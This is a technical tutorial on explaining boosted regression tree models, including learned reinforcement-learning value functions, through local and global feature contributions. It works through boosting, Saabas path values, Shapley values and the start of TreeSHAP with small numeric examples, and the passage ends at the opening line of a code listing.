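# Local and global feature contributions for boosted regression trees, and their use in explaining learned value functions

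## Boosted regression trees, value functions and feature contributions

A boosted regression tree model predicts a number by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. These models suit tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as an age or a battery level. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, described tree-based models as the most popular non-linear models in use. But a sum of several thousand trees is too complicated for a person to understand by reading it. Feature-contribution methods partly solve this problem by dividing a prediction among the input features, giving each feature a signed amount.

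The same methods also apply to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Many reinforcement learning systems contain a function that estimates future reward. If that function is a boosted tree model, or if one closely approximates it, contributions show which features of a situation raise the estimate and which lower it.

### How a regression tree predicts

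A decision tree is a set of yes/no questions about the input, usually of the form "is this feature below this threshold?". *A Review of Interpretability Methods for Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Gonçalves and de Carvalho, 2025) uses "root" for the position of the first question, "node" for the position of each later question, and "leaf" for the end of a branch. The questions applied to an input from root to leaf form its path, and the length of the longest path is the tree's depth. In a regression tree, every leaf holds a number, which is the prediction for every input that reaches it.

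The training algorithm chooses the questions one at a time, picking at each node the feature and threshold that most reduce the error on the training examples there. If the error is the squared difference between prediction and target, the best number for a leaf is the average target of its training examples. The number of training examples that reach a node is called the node's cover. Some explanation methods use it to average over a feature whose value they treat as unknown.

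A tree's output is therefore constant within regions of the input space and jumps at the thresholds between them. Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025), in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, consider this an advantage for problems such as inventory management, where the right action changes abruptly once stock falls to a certain level.

### Boosting, with two steps worked out

One small tree is a crude predictor. Boosting improves on it by training trees in sequence, each on the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The appendix of *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) sets out the procedure for squared error. The model starts from a constant F₀, the average of the targets. The algorithm then computes each example's residual, which is its target minus the model's current prediction, fits a new tree to the residuals, multiplies the tree's output by a learning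 rate and adds the result to the model. After K rounds the model is

F(x) = F₀ + ε·h₁(x) + ε·h₂(x) + … + ε·h_K(x),

where h_k is the k-th tree and ε is the learning rate, a number that is usually well below 1. A small ε makes each tree correct only part of the remaining error, which guards against fitting the noise in the training data.

Suppose a warehouse robot can be in four situations, which differ in two features: whether the battery is charged and whether an item is within reach. The target is the number of points the robot went on to collect. Each tree has a single split, and ε is 0.5.

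| Charged | In reach | Target | F₀ | Residual | h₁ | F₁ | Residual | h₂ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 10 | −6 | −4 | 8 | −4 | −3 | 6.5 |
| No | Yes | 8 | 10 | −2 | −4 | 8 | 0 | +3 | 9.5 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 10 | 0 | +4 | 12 | −2 | −3 | 10.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 18 | 10 | +8 | +4 | 12 | +6 | +3 | 13.5 |

The average target is 10, so F₀ is 10 everywhere. Splitting on the battery gives two groups with average residuals of −4 and +4, while splitting on reach gives −3 and +3. The battery split removes more squared error, so the first tree uses it, and half of the tree's output is added to the model. The new residuals are −4, 0, −2 and 6. A battery split would now give −2 and +2, while a reach split still gives −3 and +3, so the second tree splits on reach. The total squared error falls from 104 to 56 after the first tree and to 29 after the second.

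That total cannot fall below 4, however many single-split trees are added. A charged battery is worth 6 points when nothing is within reach and 10 points when something is. Each single-split tree uses only one feature, so a sum of them cannot represent an interaction, where the benefit of one feature depends on another. A tree of depth two can, because its second split applies only to inputs on one side of the first.

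For loss functions other than squared error, the algorithm replaces the residual with the negative gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing the prediction would reduce the loss fastest. This is why the method is commonly called gradient boosting. Practical models are far larger than the example. The mortality-risk model that Lundberg and colleagues trained on health-survey data had a learning rate of 0.001 and 6,765 trees of depth up to four, too many for printing an input's path through each tree to help.

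### States, returns and value functions

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state s, which for a tree model is a list of feature values, and takes an action a. It receives a reward r, a single number, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The agent's policy π is its rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step t onwards, with later rewards discounted:

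G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The return depends partly on chance, so the useful quantity is its expected value. Fuhrer and colleagues give the two standard definitions. The state value V_π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a first, regardless of what π would choose, and then follows π. The difference Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is the action's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is to take a first than to follow π from the start.

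Since the return equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step, values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

V_π(s) = E[ r + γ·V_π(s′) ],

where E stands for the average over the actions that π may choose and over the rewards and next states that may follow. For action values the corresponding equation is Q_π(s, a) = E[ r + γ·Q_π(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π in the next state.

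In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) uses the example of a three-cell corridor. Leaving by the far end gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For an agent that always heads for the far end, the last cell has a value of 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the first cell 0.81. Stepping backwards from the middle cell, then heading for the far end, has an action value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

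### Why a learned value can be wrong

These numbers are exact because the corridor is tiny and its rules are simple. In most tasks the agent has to estimate values from its own experience alone. Murphy follows Q-learning, an algorithm that moves its estimate for a state and action towards the reward received plus γ times the highest current estimate in the next state. All estimates begin at zero, so even in the corridor they start out wrong. The first run that reaches the rewarded exit corrects the estimate for the last cell, and the second run corrects the middle cell. The first cell stays at 0 until the third run, though its true value is 0.81.

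In larger tasks, errors in the learned values have several sources. The most direct way to learn a value is to follow the policy to the end of each episode and average the returns, but each return is a sum of many random rewards, so the average is noisy unless the agent collects a great many returns. Q-learning updates its estimates before the episode ends by bootstrapping, which means that its target includes its own estimate for the next state. An error in one state's estimate therefore spreads to the states that lead to it.

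Bootstrapping can also make learning diverge. Murphy describes a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward, and therefore every true value, is zero. The function being fitted could represent these values exactly, yet its parameters grow without limit. The divergence comes from combining bootstrapping, a fitted function instead of a table with one entry per state, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. A boosted tree model is also a fitted function, so using one does not by itself prevent this problem.

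Another error, maximization bias, makes value estimates too high. Suppose an agent can stop now for a reward of 0, or move for a reward of 0 to a second state with many actions, each with a very noisy reward that averages −0.1. Moving is the worse choice, but the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be above zero, so a learner that uses it as the value of the second state will overrate that state.

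A feature's contribution to a value estimate explains the estimate, including any errors in it. If the feature "item within reach" raises the predicted return by 5 points, having an item within reach may really add that much, or the learner may have overestimated the value of the states where this happens. The contribution is the same in either case. Values also depend on the agent's policy, so a feature can contribute little because the agent makes poor use of it.

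### Additive, local and global explanations

In the robot example the final prediction for a charged battery with an item in reach was 13.5. It is easy to take apart: 10 from the constant, 2 from the battery tree (half of 4) and 1.5 from the reach tree (half of 3). That is already an additive explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the general form as

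g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁·z₁ + φ₂·z₂ + … + φ_M·z_M,

where M is the number of features, z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the baseline and φ_i is the contribution of feature i. Contributions carry a sign and have the same unit as the prediction. In a value function, that unit is return.

With every feature present, the baseline and the contributions should add up exactly to the model's prediction: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call it completeness and write it as the contributions summing to the prediction minus the baseline.

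The usual baseline is the average prediction over some reference data, which is the best guess for someone who knows none of the features. Sarpong and Commey also list an input of all zeros and an input with every feature at its average value. For a non-linear model, the prediction at the average input generally differs from the average prediction. Contributions are always relative to the baseline, so a state with a high estimated value may still have mostly negative contributions if the reference states have even higher values on average.

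Local accuracy fixes the sum of the feature contributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For the robot, the division was obvious because each tree used one feature. When a tree splits on two features along the same path, their effects mix, and any pair of contributions with the right sum is locally accurate. A method needs further rules to choose among these pairs, including a rule for what the model predicts when a feature is "absent", since a tree normally needs a value for every feature it splits on. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of such assumptions, and they want studies to report them with the results.

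An explanation of one prediction is local. A global explanation summarises how much each feature matters to the model over a whole set of inputs, often as the average size of its local contributions with the signs dropped. The two can rank features in opposite orders. Let a model of the robot's return start from 50 points, add 5 if the battery is charged, subtract 5 if it is not, and subtract 40 if a fault light is on. Half of all states have a charged battery, and one state in a hundred has the fault light on, regardless of the battery. Because the model only adds separate effects, each contribution is the feature's effect minus its average effect:

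| | Average effect | Contribution in a typical state | Contribution when the fault light is on | Average size over all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0 | +5 or −5 | +5 or −5 | 5 |
| Fault light | −0.4 | +0.4 | −39.6 | 0.79 |

The baseline is 49.6. By the global measure, the battery matters about six times as much as the fault light, but in the rare state with a fault, the light matters about eight times as much as the battery. Someone who had left the light out of the report as unimportant could not explain why the estimate fell so sharply in that state.

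The same pattern appears in real data. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) modelled the survival of 9,932 people for up to twenty years. Age was the most important risk factor overall, while systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority with high readings. A single average per feature combines how often an effect occurs with how large it is when present.

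### Two trees to calculate on

The 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues also contains two trees small enough to work through by hand. Both take two yes/no features, Fever and Cough, and their output can be read as a risk score.

```
Model A (average output 20)

Fever?
|-- No  --> Cough?
|           |-- No  --> 0
|           |-- Yes --> 0
|-- Yes --> Cough?
            |-- No  --> 0
            |-- Yes --> 80


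Model B (average output 25)

Cough?
|-- No  --> Fever?
|           |-- No  --> 0
|           |-- Yes --> 0
|-- Yes --> Fever?
            |-- No  --> 10
            |-- Yes --> 90
```

Each of the four leaves holds the same number of training examples, so the average outputs are (0 + 0 + 0 + 80)/4 = 20 and (0 + 0 + 10 + 90)/4 = 25. Equal leaves also make the two symptoms statistically independent, so a cough is as common among people with a fever as among people without one. One split in each tree seems pointless because both of its leaves output 0. Lundberg and colleagues rounded away small differences between those leaves, which were the reason the splits were kept during training.

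Model A is a logical AND, so its output is high only if both symptoms are present. Model B is the same function plus 10 points whenever Cough is present. This makes Cough the more important feature in Model B, so Model B splits on it first. The two models test for consistency, which requires that a feature's contribution not fall when a model changes to rely on that feature more. A method is inconsistent if it gives Cough a smaller contribution in Model B than in Model A.

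Lundberg and colleagues compute feature contributions as Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of the Shapley values for each function. One can therefore explain a boosted model by computing the contributions for each tree separately, multiplying them by ε and adding them up.

The input to explain is a person with both symptoms. Model A outputs 80 for that person, 60 above its average, and Model B outputs 90, 65 above its average. An additive explanation has to divide those 60 and 65 points between Fever and Cough.

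## Compute local contributions along the decision path

One way to divide those points is to follow the person through the tree and record how the expected output changes at each question. Ando Saabas introduced this method in a 2014 blog post about random forests, which average many separately trained trees, and released it as a Python package, TreeInterpreter. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) calls the results conditional feature contributions. Other authors call them Saabas values.

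### From the root to the leaf

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every node a value v, the tree's average output over the training examples that reach it. A leaf's value is its own prediction. Any other node's value is the average of its two children's values, weighted by cover.
2. Send the input down the tree and list the nodes on its path: t₀ (the root), t₁, and so on to t_d (the leaf).
3. At each step, subtract the value of the current node from the value of the next one, and credit the difference to the feature that the current node splits on. If a feature occurs more than once on the path, add up its differences.
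4. Do this for every tree, multiply by the learning rate ε and add up the results for each feature.

In Model A, the root has a value of 20. For a person with both symptoms, the Fever question leads to a node with a value of 40, the average of 0 and 80, so Fever gets 20 points. The Cough question then leads to the leaf with a value of 80, so Cough gets 40 points.

Loecher reproduces Saabas's example of a tree that predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. The average price is 22.60, and the tree predicts 12.95 for one neighbourhood. The number of rooms contributes −2.64, the share of lower-status residents −5.04 and nitric oxide pollution −1.96. Apart from rounding, these contributions add up to the difference between the average and the prediction.

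Local accuracy holds because the intermediate values cancel. Adding up all the differences along a path gives

[v(t₁) − v(t₀)] + [v(t₂) − v(t₁)] + … + [v(t_d) − v(t_(d−1))] = v(t_d) − v(t₀),

which is the tree's prediction minus its root value. For the whole boosted model,

F(x) = [F₀ + ε·(sum of all root values)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

and the part in square brackets is the baseline. With squared error, no regularisation and every tree trained on all the examples, the residuals average zero at the start of each round. Every root value is then zero and the baseline is simply F₀.

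The result looks like a linear regression. However, *Why model interpretation?*, a copy of Saabas's original post, notes that a feature's contribution in a tree depends on the other features, because they help determine the path, whereas a regression coefficient is the same for every input. A feature that the path never tests contributes zero in that tree.

As long as each leaf keeps its real output, the proof holds for any values of v at the inner nodes, not just averages, because they cancel in the same way. Checking that the contributions add up will therefore not reveal badly chosen inner-node values, and this mistake is easier to make with boosting.

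### Node values in boosted trees

All the trees in a random forest predict the same target, so the average target of the examples at a node is an obvious choice for the node's value. In a boosted model, the trees predict residuals, so averages of the original targets are on the wrong scale, and even averages of the residuals may not match the leaf values. With absolute error loss, for example, a leaf holds the median residual of its examples instead of the mean.

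Regularisation creates another mismatch. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, applies an L2 penalty, which charges the tree for the squared size of its leaf values and so pulls them towards zero. For squared error, the leaf value is

ε·(sum of residuals in the leaf) / (n + λ),

where n is the number of training examples in the leaf and λ is the strength of the penalty. Small leaves shrink more than large ones, so the average of two leaf values, weighted by cover, generally differs from the value their parent would have had as a leaf. The learning rate does not cause this problem if it multiplies every node equally. It causes an error if a program subtracts an unscaled node average from a leaf value that already includes ε.

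Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Unpack Local Model Interpretation for GBDT*, solve this by working backwards from the leaf values. (GBDT stands for gradient boosting decision trees.) They start from a random forest method, which *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) also covers, that follows the percentage of positive examples from node to node. In their version, a parent's score S is either the plain average of its children's scores or the average weighted by cover:

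S_parent = (S_left + S_right) / 2

S_parent = (n_left·S_left + n_right·S_right) / (n_left + n_right)

They call the change in score from parent to child a local increment. In their example tree, a parent with a score of 0.077 has two leaves with scores of 0.085 and 0.069, so that split adds or subtracts 0.008. A longer path has increments of −0.0201 for one feature, −0.0073 for another, and −0.0015 and +0.0010 for a third, which the path splits on twice. These add up to −0.0279, the difference between the score of the leaf at the end of the path and that of the root.

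The plain average can be computed from the saved model alone, which is useful because that model may not include the covers. But it weights both branches equally, so a leaf with ten examples influences its parent as much as a sibling with ten thousand. Fang and colleagues recovered the covers by running the training data through the finished model.

They tested both versions on fraud detection for the payment service Alipay, using customer-reported frauds and a 1% sample of normal transactions. They ranked the features by median contribution and compared the top 10 to 50 with a ranking by information value, a measure of how well a feature predicts fraud. The cover-weighted version agreed best with that ranking, and both versions agreed better than the older method did on a random forest. This is weak evidence about local explanations because it concerns overall rankings and the forest was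 a different model. Fraud experts also reviewed one transaction, which is more informative. The contributions identified several features that the experts considered risky in that transaction despite their low overall ranking, but missed two others, mainly because the trees seldom split on them.

*Implementing local-explainability in Gradient Boosting Trees* (Delgado-Panadero, Hernández-Lorca and colleagues, 2024) takes a node's value to be the average residual that the training algorithm computes there. It defines the node's residue as this value minus the parent's value. The sum of a feature's residues over all trees is its Feature Contribution. XDQN, a reinforcement learning method covered in a later section, uses Feature Contributions to explain action values.

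Their main formula writes the whole model as a sum of residues:

F(x) = Σ_l Σ_j ε·g_l(s_j),

where s_j is the j-th decision on the path through tree l and g_l(s_j) is its residue. Each tree's sum starts with the root value. This is the cancelling sum from above, and it needs no assumptions about the data. The pseudocode in the paper stops before it reaches the leaf, so an implementation should follow the formula instead.

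For a residue to measure the effect of a decision regardless of the decisions before it, the features must not interact, as well as being statistically independent. Delgado-Panadero and colleagues argue that independence is enough. In Model A, however, Fever and Cough are independent, but learning that a person has a cough raises the expected output from 20 to 40 if nothing is known about fever, and from 40 to 80 if the person is known to have a fever.

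The experiments used small models, mostly of ten trees, on data about 442 diabetes patients and 1,030 concrete samples. Adding a near-copy of the most important feature left the two features with about the same total credit as the original had received alone. How the two features shared it depended on the random seed, because the trees could split on either. Adding noise to the most important feature tended to reduce its contribution, though not steadily, and other features gained credit.

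Delgado-Panadero and colleagues also compared Feature Contribution with Shapley values and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. The contributions resembled the Shapley values but differed from LIME's. In a last test, they made an artificial outlier in each dataset by setting one feature far above its normal range and every other feature to its average. Feature Contribution gave the extreme feature more credit than Shapley values did, though neither method gave it most of the credit. They consider this an advantage, but the evidence is weak because they tested only one outlier per dataset and did not establish how much the models relied on the extreme feature.

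Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, deals with the L2 penalty directly. Sun gives each inner node the value it would have had if the tree had stopped growing there:

p(t) = ε·(sum of residuals at t) / (n_t + λ).

The contributions are again differences along the path, with p in place of v. Since p already includes ε, the last step of the procedure must not multiply by ε again. Sun calls this method Prediction Decomposition Attribution, or PreDecomp.

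A small example of Sun's shows how the rules differ. Three training examples have targets of 0, 1 and −1, the starting prediction is 0, and both λ and ε are 1. The tree's only split sends the first two examples left and the last one right. The left leaf is (0 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3 and the right leaf is −1/(1 + 1) = −1/2. For an input that goes left, the rules give:

| Rule for the root | Root value | Contribution of the split feature | Prediction |
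|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (Fang and colleagues) | −1/12 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Cover-weighted average (Fang and colleagues) | 1/18 | 5/18 | 1/3 |
| PreDecomp (Sun) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All three are locally accurate, yet the largest contribution is one and a half times the smallest. Sun prefers PreDecomp partly because its root value is stable. In this example, a different feature offers an equally good split that puts the targets 0 and −1 together. Using that split would change the cover-weighted root value from 1/18 to −1/18, while PreDecomp's would stay at 0. However, PreDecomp's baseline is not the average prediction, which is 1/18 in this tree. Cover weights are the right choice for contributions relative to the average prediction. XGBoost and the explanation package shap use them in their fast approximate modes.

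The choice matters less as nodes hold more examples. If the loss is squared error and there is no penalty, then cover weights, average residuals and PreDecomp give the same contributions once they are on the same scale. Sun proves that PreDecomp recovers each feature's separate effect given unlimited data and enough trees, but only if the features are independent and their true effects add together. Sun's experiments test TreeInner, a global importance score covered in a later section, so they do not show whether PreDecomp's local contributions are better than the alternatives.

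### Why the order of the questions matters

In Model B, the root has a value of 25. The Cough question now comes first, and for the same person it leads to a node with a value of 50, the average of 10 and 90. The Fever question then leads to the leaf with a value of 90. Cough gets 25 points and Fever gets 40.

Cough's contribution has fallen from 40 to 25, although Model B relies on it more. The method also ranks Cough below Fever in Model B, although Cough is the more important feature there. The method is therefore inconsistent, as Lundberg and colleagues showed with these two trees. Choosing a different node-value rule from those above does not fix this, because they all give the same numbers when the leaves are equally large and there is no penalty.

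The cause is the order of the questions. Each model's predictions could come from a tree that asks about either symptom first, and the contributions depend on which tree it is:

| | Fever first | Cough first |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of Model A | Fever 20, **Cough 40** | Fever 40, Cough 20 |
| Predictions of Model B | Fever 20, Cough 45 | Fever 40, **Cough 25** |

The bold entries are Cough's contributions in the original trees. Within either column, Cough gains 5 points from Model A to Model B, as it should. Its contribution falls between the bold entries only because the split order also changed. Another problem, visible in the rows, is that two trees can make identical predictions for every possible person but have different explanations.

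The effect grows with depth. Suppose a tree outputs 1,024 if ten independent yes/no features are all "yes", and 0 otherwise, with each answer equally likely. Its average output is 1. Each "yes" on the path doubles the expected output, so the feature at the root gets a contribution of 1 and the last feature gets 512, although all ten affect the output equally. Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in such trees and consider it especially troubling because training tends to put the most important features near the root.

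Features near the root do not always get less credit, however. If a tree outputs 100 when a person has at least one of two symptoms, its average output is 75. When the person has the symptom tested first, the output is certain to be 100, so that symptom gets all 25 points and the other gets none. *Random forest interpretation* (2016), a later post by Saabas, discusses exclusive or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the feature tested last gets all the credit. The direction of the bias depends on how the features interact. Order makes no difference if the features are independent and their effects add up, as in the robot example with its single-split trees.

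Shapley values, the subject of the next section, avoid the problem by averaging over all possible orders.

### Agreement with Shapley values on real data

The main advantage of the path method is speed. Once the node values are stored, explaining a prediction takes about as much work as making it. The mortality model, with 6,765 trees of depth up to four, would need at most 27,060 subtractions per prediction. In *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, Loecher and Qi (2021) described the method as orders of magnitude faster than computing Shapley values and asked how much accuracy is lost in exchange.

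Loecher and Qi trained random forests and XGBoost models on 164 public classification datasets. For every feature in every dataset, they calculated the correlation between its Saabas values and its Shapley values across inputs. The correlations were very strong for both types of model. Many were close to 1 only because the feature hardly mattered, so they repeated the analysis with only the features that made up 80% of the total importance in each dataset. This removed about half of the features, and the remaining correlations were still strong.

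A correlation of this kind shows that two sets of contributions rise and fall together, but one set could be consistently half the size of the other. A feature near the root could therefore have a high correlation and still receive too little credit compared with other features in the same prediction. In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) compared the sizes of the contributions within each prediction, which provides a check on this. They used ensembles of 1,000 highly randomised trees that recognised digits from pixels or from the segments of a display. The average correlation between Saabas and Shapley values was close to 1, although it varied between inputs.

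Loecher and Qi also tested whether the importance scores reflected how useful the features were for prediction. They retrained the model on random subsets of features, several thousand per dataset in the design they followed, and correlated the model's error with the total importance of the included features. The correlations were almost identical for the two methods. In a few datasets, models that included features with higher total importance had larger errors, which they suspect is due to overfitting.

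Their study covered only classification, whereas a value function is a regression model. Lai (2022), in *Explainable Scores For Randomized Tree Ensembles*, describes a follow-up study with Loecher that included regression data. The bias from depth was obvious in single trees but almost disappeared in ensembles. The retraining results for XGBoost did not include regression, so there is less evidence for boosted regression trees than for forests and classifiers.

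The agreement has a theoretical explanation. Lundberg and colleagues proved that Saabas values equal Shapley values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with random splits on yes/no features, because every feature order then occurs equally often. Boosted trees, however, are usually shallow, and training picks the best available split instead of a random one. With a small learning rate, the residuals barely change between rounds, so consecutive trees may make the same splits in the same order. Adding more such trees does little to vary the order unless training also leaves random features or examples out of each tree.

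Saabas values and Shapley values can differ noticeably when a model has few, deep trees. Lundberg and colleagues trained 50 trees of depth up to 30 to score the sentiment of tweets about airlines. In each of 2,928 test tweets, they took the word feature with the most negative contribution and replaced its value with that from a random training tweet. If the feature had lowered the score, the score should now rise. Shapley values produced the largest total rise of the five methods tested, which included Saabas values. For a model like this, comparing the two methods on a sample of inputs would show whether Saabas values, which are faster to compute, are good enough.

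Both methods explain whatever the trees have learned, so they can agree closely even when the contributions don't reflect real effects. Loecher trained a random forest on survival data from the Titanic and included each passenger's ID number, which has no bearing on survival. Both methods gave the ID a substantial overall score, and the Saabas score stayed high even after Loecher shuffled the IDs. The trees had used the ID to fit noise, and the same training examples that made those splits look useful also determined the values of the nodes below them.

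## Compute local contributions as Shapley values

The path method takes features in the order a tree happens to test them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages a feature's contribution over every possible order.

### Averaging over orders

Let f_x(S) be the model's expected output for an input x when only the features in the set S have known values. Computing the Shapley value of feature i takes four steps:

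1. Put the M features in some order.
2. Start with no known features and add them one at a time in that order.
3. When feature i joins, record the change in the expected output.
4. Do this for all M! possible orders and average the recorded changes.

Lundberg and colleagues write this as

φ_i = (1/M!) · Σ_R [ f_x(P_i(R) ∪ {i}) − f_x(P_i(R)) ],

where R runs over the orders and P_i(R) is the set of features that come before i in order R.

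For a person with both symptoms, the two example trees have these expected outputs:

| Known features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

If Fever comes first in Model B, it raises the output from 25 to 45, and Cough then raises it to 90. If Cough comes first, it raises the output from 25 to 50, and Fever then raises it to 90. Averaging over the two orders gives Fever (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and Cough (45 + 25)/2 = 35. These sum to 65, the difference between the prediction and the average output. In Model A, each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so each gets 30.

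Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, but many of these give the same change, because only the set of features before i matters and not their arrangement. Grouping the orders by that set gives the more common formula

φ_i = Σ_(S ⊆ N∖{i}) [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S) ],

where N is the set of all features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair. Every set size thus has the same total weight.

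Lundberg and colleagues use the name SHAP values, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, for Shapley values computed from expected model outputs in this way.

### What makes the Shapley value unique

Lundberg and colleagues justify the choice of Shapley values by three properties:

- Local accuracy, where the baseline is f_x(∅).
- Consistency: suppose that, whichever other features are known, adding feature i changes the expected output of a new model by at least as much as it changed that of the old one. Then φ_i must not be lower in the new model.
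- Missingness: a feature that never changes the expected output, whichever other features are known, gets zero.

Shapley values are consistent on the two example trees. Cough adds 20 or 40 points in Model A, depending on whether Fever is already known, and 25 or 45 in Model B. Consistency therefore requires that Cough's contribution not fall from Model A to Model B, and its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Fever adds 20 or 40 points in both models, so its contribution must stay the same, and its Shapley value is 30 in both. The path method is inconsistent because it gives Fever 20 points in Model A and 40 in Model B.

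According to Lundberg and colleagues, only Shapley values have all three properties. The result also requires a fourth property, symmetry, which means that two features that make the same difference to every set get equal contributions. Without symmetry, a rule that always adds Cough before Fever would also satisfy the requirements. It gives Cough 20 and Fever 40 in Model A, and Cough 25 and Fever 40 in Model B. Both totals are right, and neither contribution falls from Model A to Model B. But the two symptoms are interchangeable in Model A, so symmetry rules out the unequal split. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) includes symmetry in its list of defining properties.

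Requiring local accuracy is also a choice. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes a wider family of measures that average the same changes but weight the set sizes differently. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every set the same weight. Suppose a tree outputs 8 if three independent yes/no features are all "yes" and 0 otherwise, with each answer equally likely. For an input with three "yes" answers, the expected output doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 as the features become known. The Shapley values are 7/3 each and add up to 7, while the Banzhaf values are 2.25 each and add up to 6.75. The missing 0.25 may not matter for ranking features, but an additive explanation has to account for the full 7.

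The theorem also takes the averages f_x(S) as given. A different rule for absent features gives different averages, which can lead to different Shapley values. The algorithms in this section use the path-dependent rule, under which two trees with identical predictions can have different averages. Shapley values therefore remove the arbitrary choice of one order, but they can still depend on the tree's structure.

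### One tree at a time

A program can explain the trees of a boosted model separately because their expected outputs add up:

F_x(S) = F₀ + ε·h₁,x(S) + ε·h₂,x(S) + … + ε·h_K,x(S).

The constant F₀ cancels in every difference F_x(S ∪ {i}) − F_x(S), so it affects only the baseline.

The calculation for each tree can also leave out the features the tree does not use. In a random order of 300 features, the six that a small tree uses are still in random order relative to each other, and adding any of the other 294 changes nothing. Witter and colleagues note that this shortcut works for Shapley and Banzhaf values but not for every member of their wider family.

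The contributions are additive only for the trees' summed output. If a program transforms that sum, for instance from log-odds into a probability, there is no simple way to convert the contributions exactly. This problem usually doesn't arise for value functions because the sum is already an estimate of the return.

Witter and colleagues use the same additivity to explain models that are not trees. They evaluate such a model on random sets of features, train XGBoost to predict the results, and compute exact Shapley values for the XGBoost model. They then estimate the Shapley values of the XGBoost model's remaining error by sampling and add the two sets of values. On eight datasets, the method's average error was up to 3.4 times lower than the best earlier estimator's, although it did worse than simpler regression when it had few samples. The method would suit a neural network value function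 when training a separate mimic model is undesirable.

### The brute-force calculation

A short recursion computes f_x(S) for one tree. If a node's feature is known, the recursion follows the input's branch. Otherwise it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by cover.

```
EXPECTED(node, x, S):
    if node is a leaf:
        return node.value
    if node.feature is in S:
        return EXPECTED(the child that x goes to, x, S)
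    return ( left.cover  * EXPECTED(left,  x, S)
           + right.cover * EXPECTED(right, x, S) ) / node.cover
```

We then call this function for every set S and insert the results into the subset formula. For M features and T trees with up to L leaves each, the running time is O(TL·2^M), so it grows in proportion to T, L and 2^M. (The 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues includes an extra factor of M, for computing the contributions of all M features.) Each extra feature doubles the work, and 30 features have more than a billion sets.

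The recursion is still worth implementing as a simple test for a faster program. Lundberg and colleagues checked their fast code against it on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes the same numbers without listing the sets. The idea is to look at one leaf at a time and work out how much of its value reaches f_x(S) for each set S. Take a leaf with value v whose path tests d different features. Each path feature j has two numbers:

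- z_j is the fraction that passes down the path when j is absent. It is the product of the cover ratios, child divided by parent, at all splits on j along the path.
- o_j is the fraction that passes when j is known. It is 1 if the input satisfies every split on j along the path, and 0 otherwise.

The leaf adds to f_x(S) its value v, multiplied by o_j for each path feature in S and by z_j for each path feature outside S. Its contribution to feature i is therefore

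v · (o_i − z_i) · Σ_s [ s!·(d − s − 1)! / d! ] · e_s,

where s runs from 0 to d − 1. Here e_s adds up, over all sets of s other path features, the product of o_j inside the set and z_j outside it.

TreeSHAP has to keep a separate total for each set size because the Shapley weight in the formula depends on that size. Sets of the same size have the same weight and can share a total, so a path with 10 features needs about 10 totals instead of 1,024 separate products.

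EXTEND adds a feature to the path and updates the totals. Each set counted so far yields two sets. The one without the new feature keeps its size, and EXTEND multiplies its product by z. The one with the new feature is one larger, and EXTEND multiplies its product by o. EXTEND also adjusts the Shapley weights, which depend on the number of features on the path.

UNWIND removes a feature from the totals in two situations. At a leaf, the sum for feature i covers only the other features, so the program removes i from the finished list instead of rebuilding the list without it. If a path splits on the same feature again, the program removes the old entry and adds one with the combined fractions. Both uses work because the totals do not depend on the order in which EXTEND added the features.

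In the listing below, EXTEND and UNWIND work on copies, list positions start at 0, and w[s] is the weighted total for sets of size s.

```
contribution[i] = 0 for every feature i
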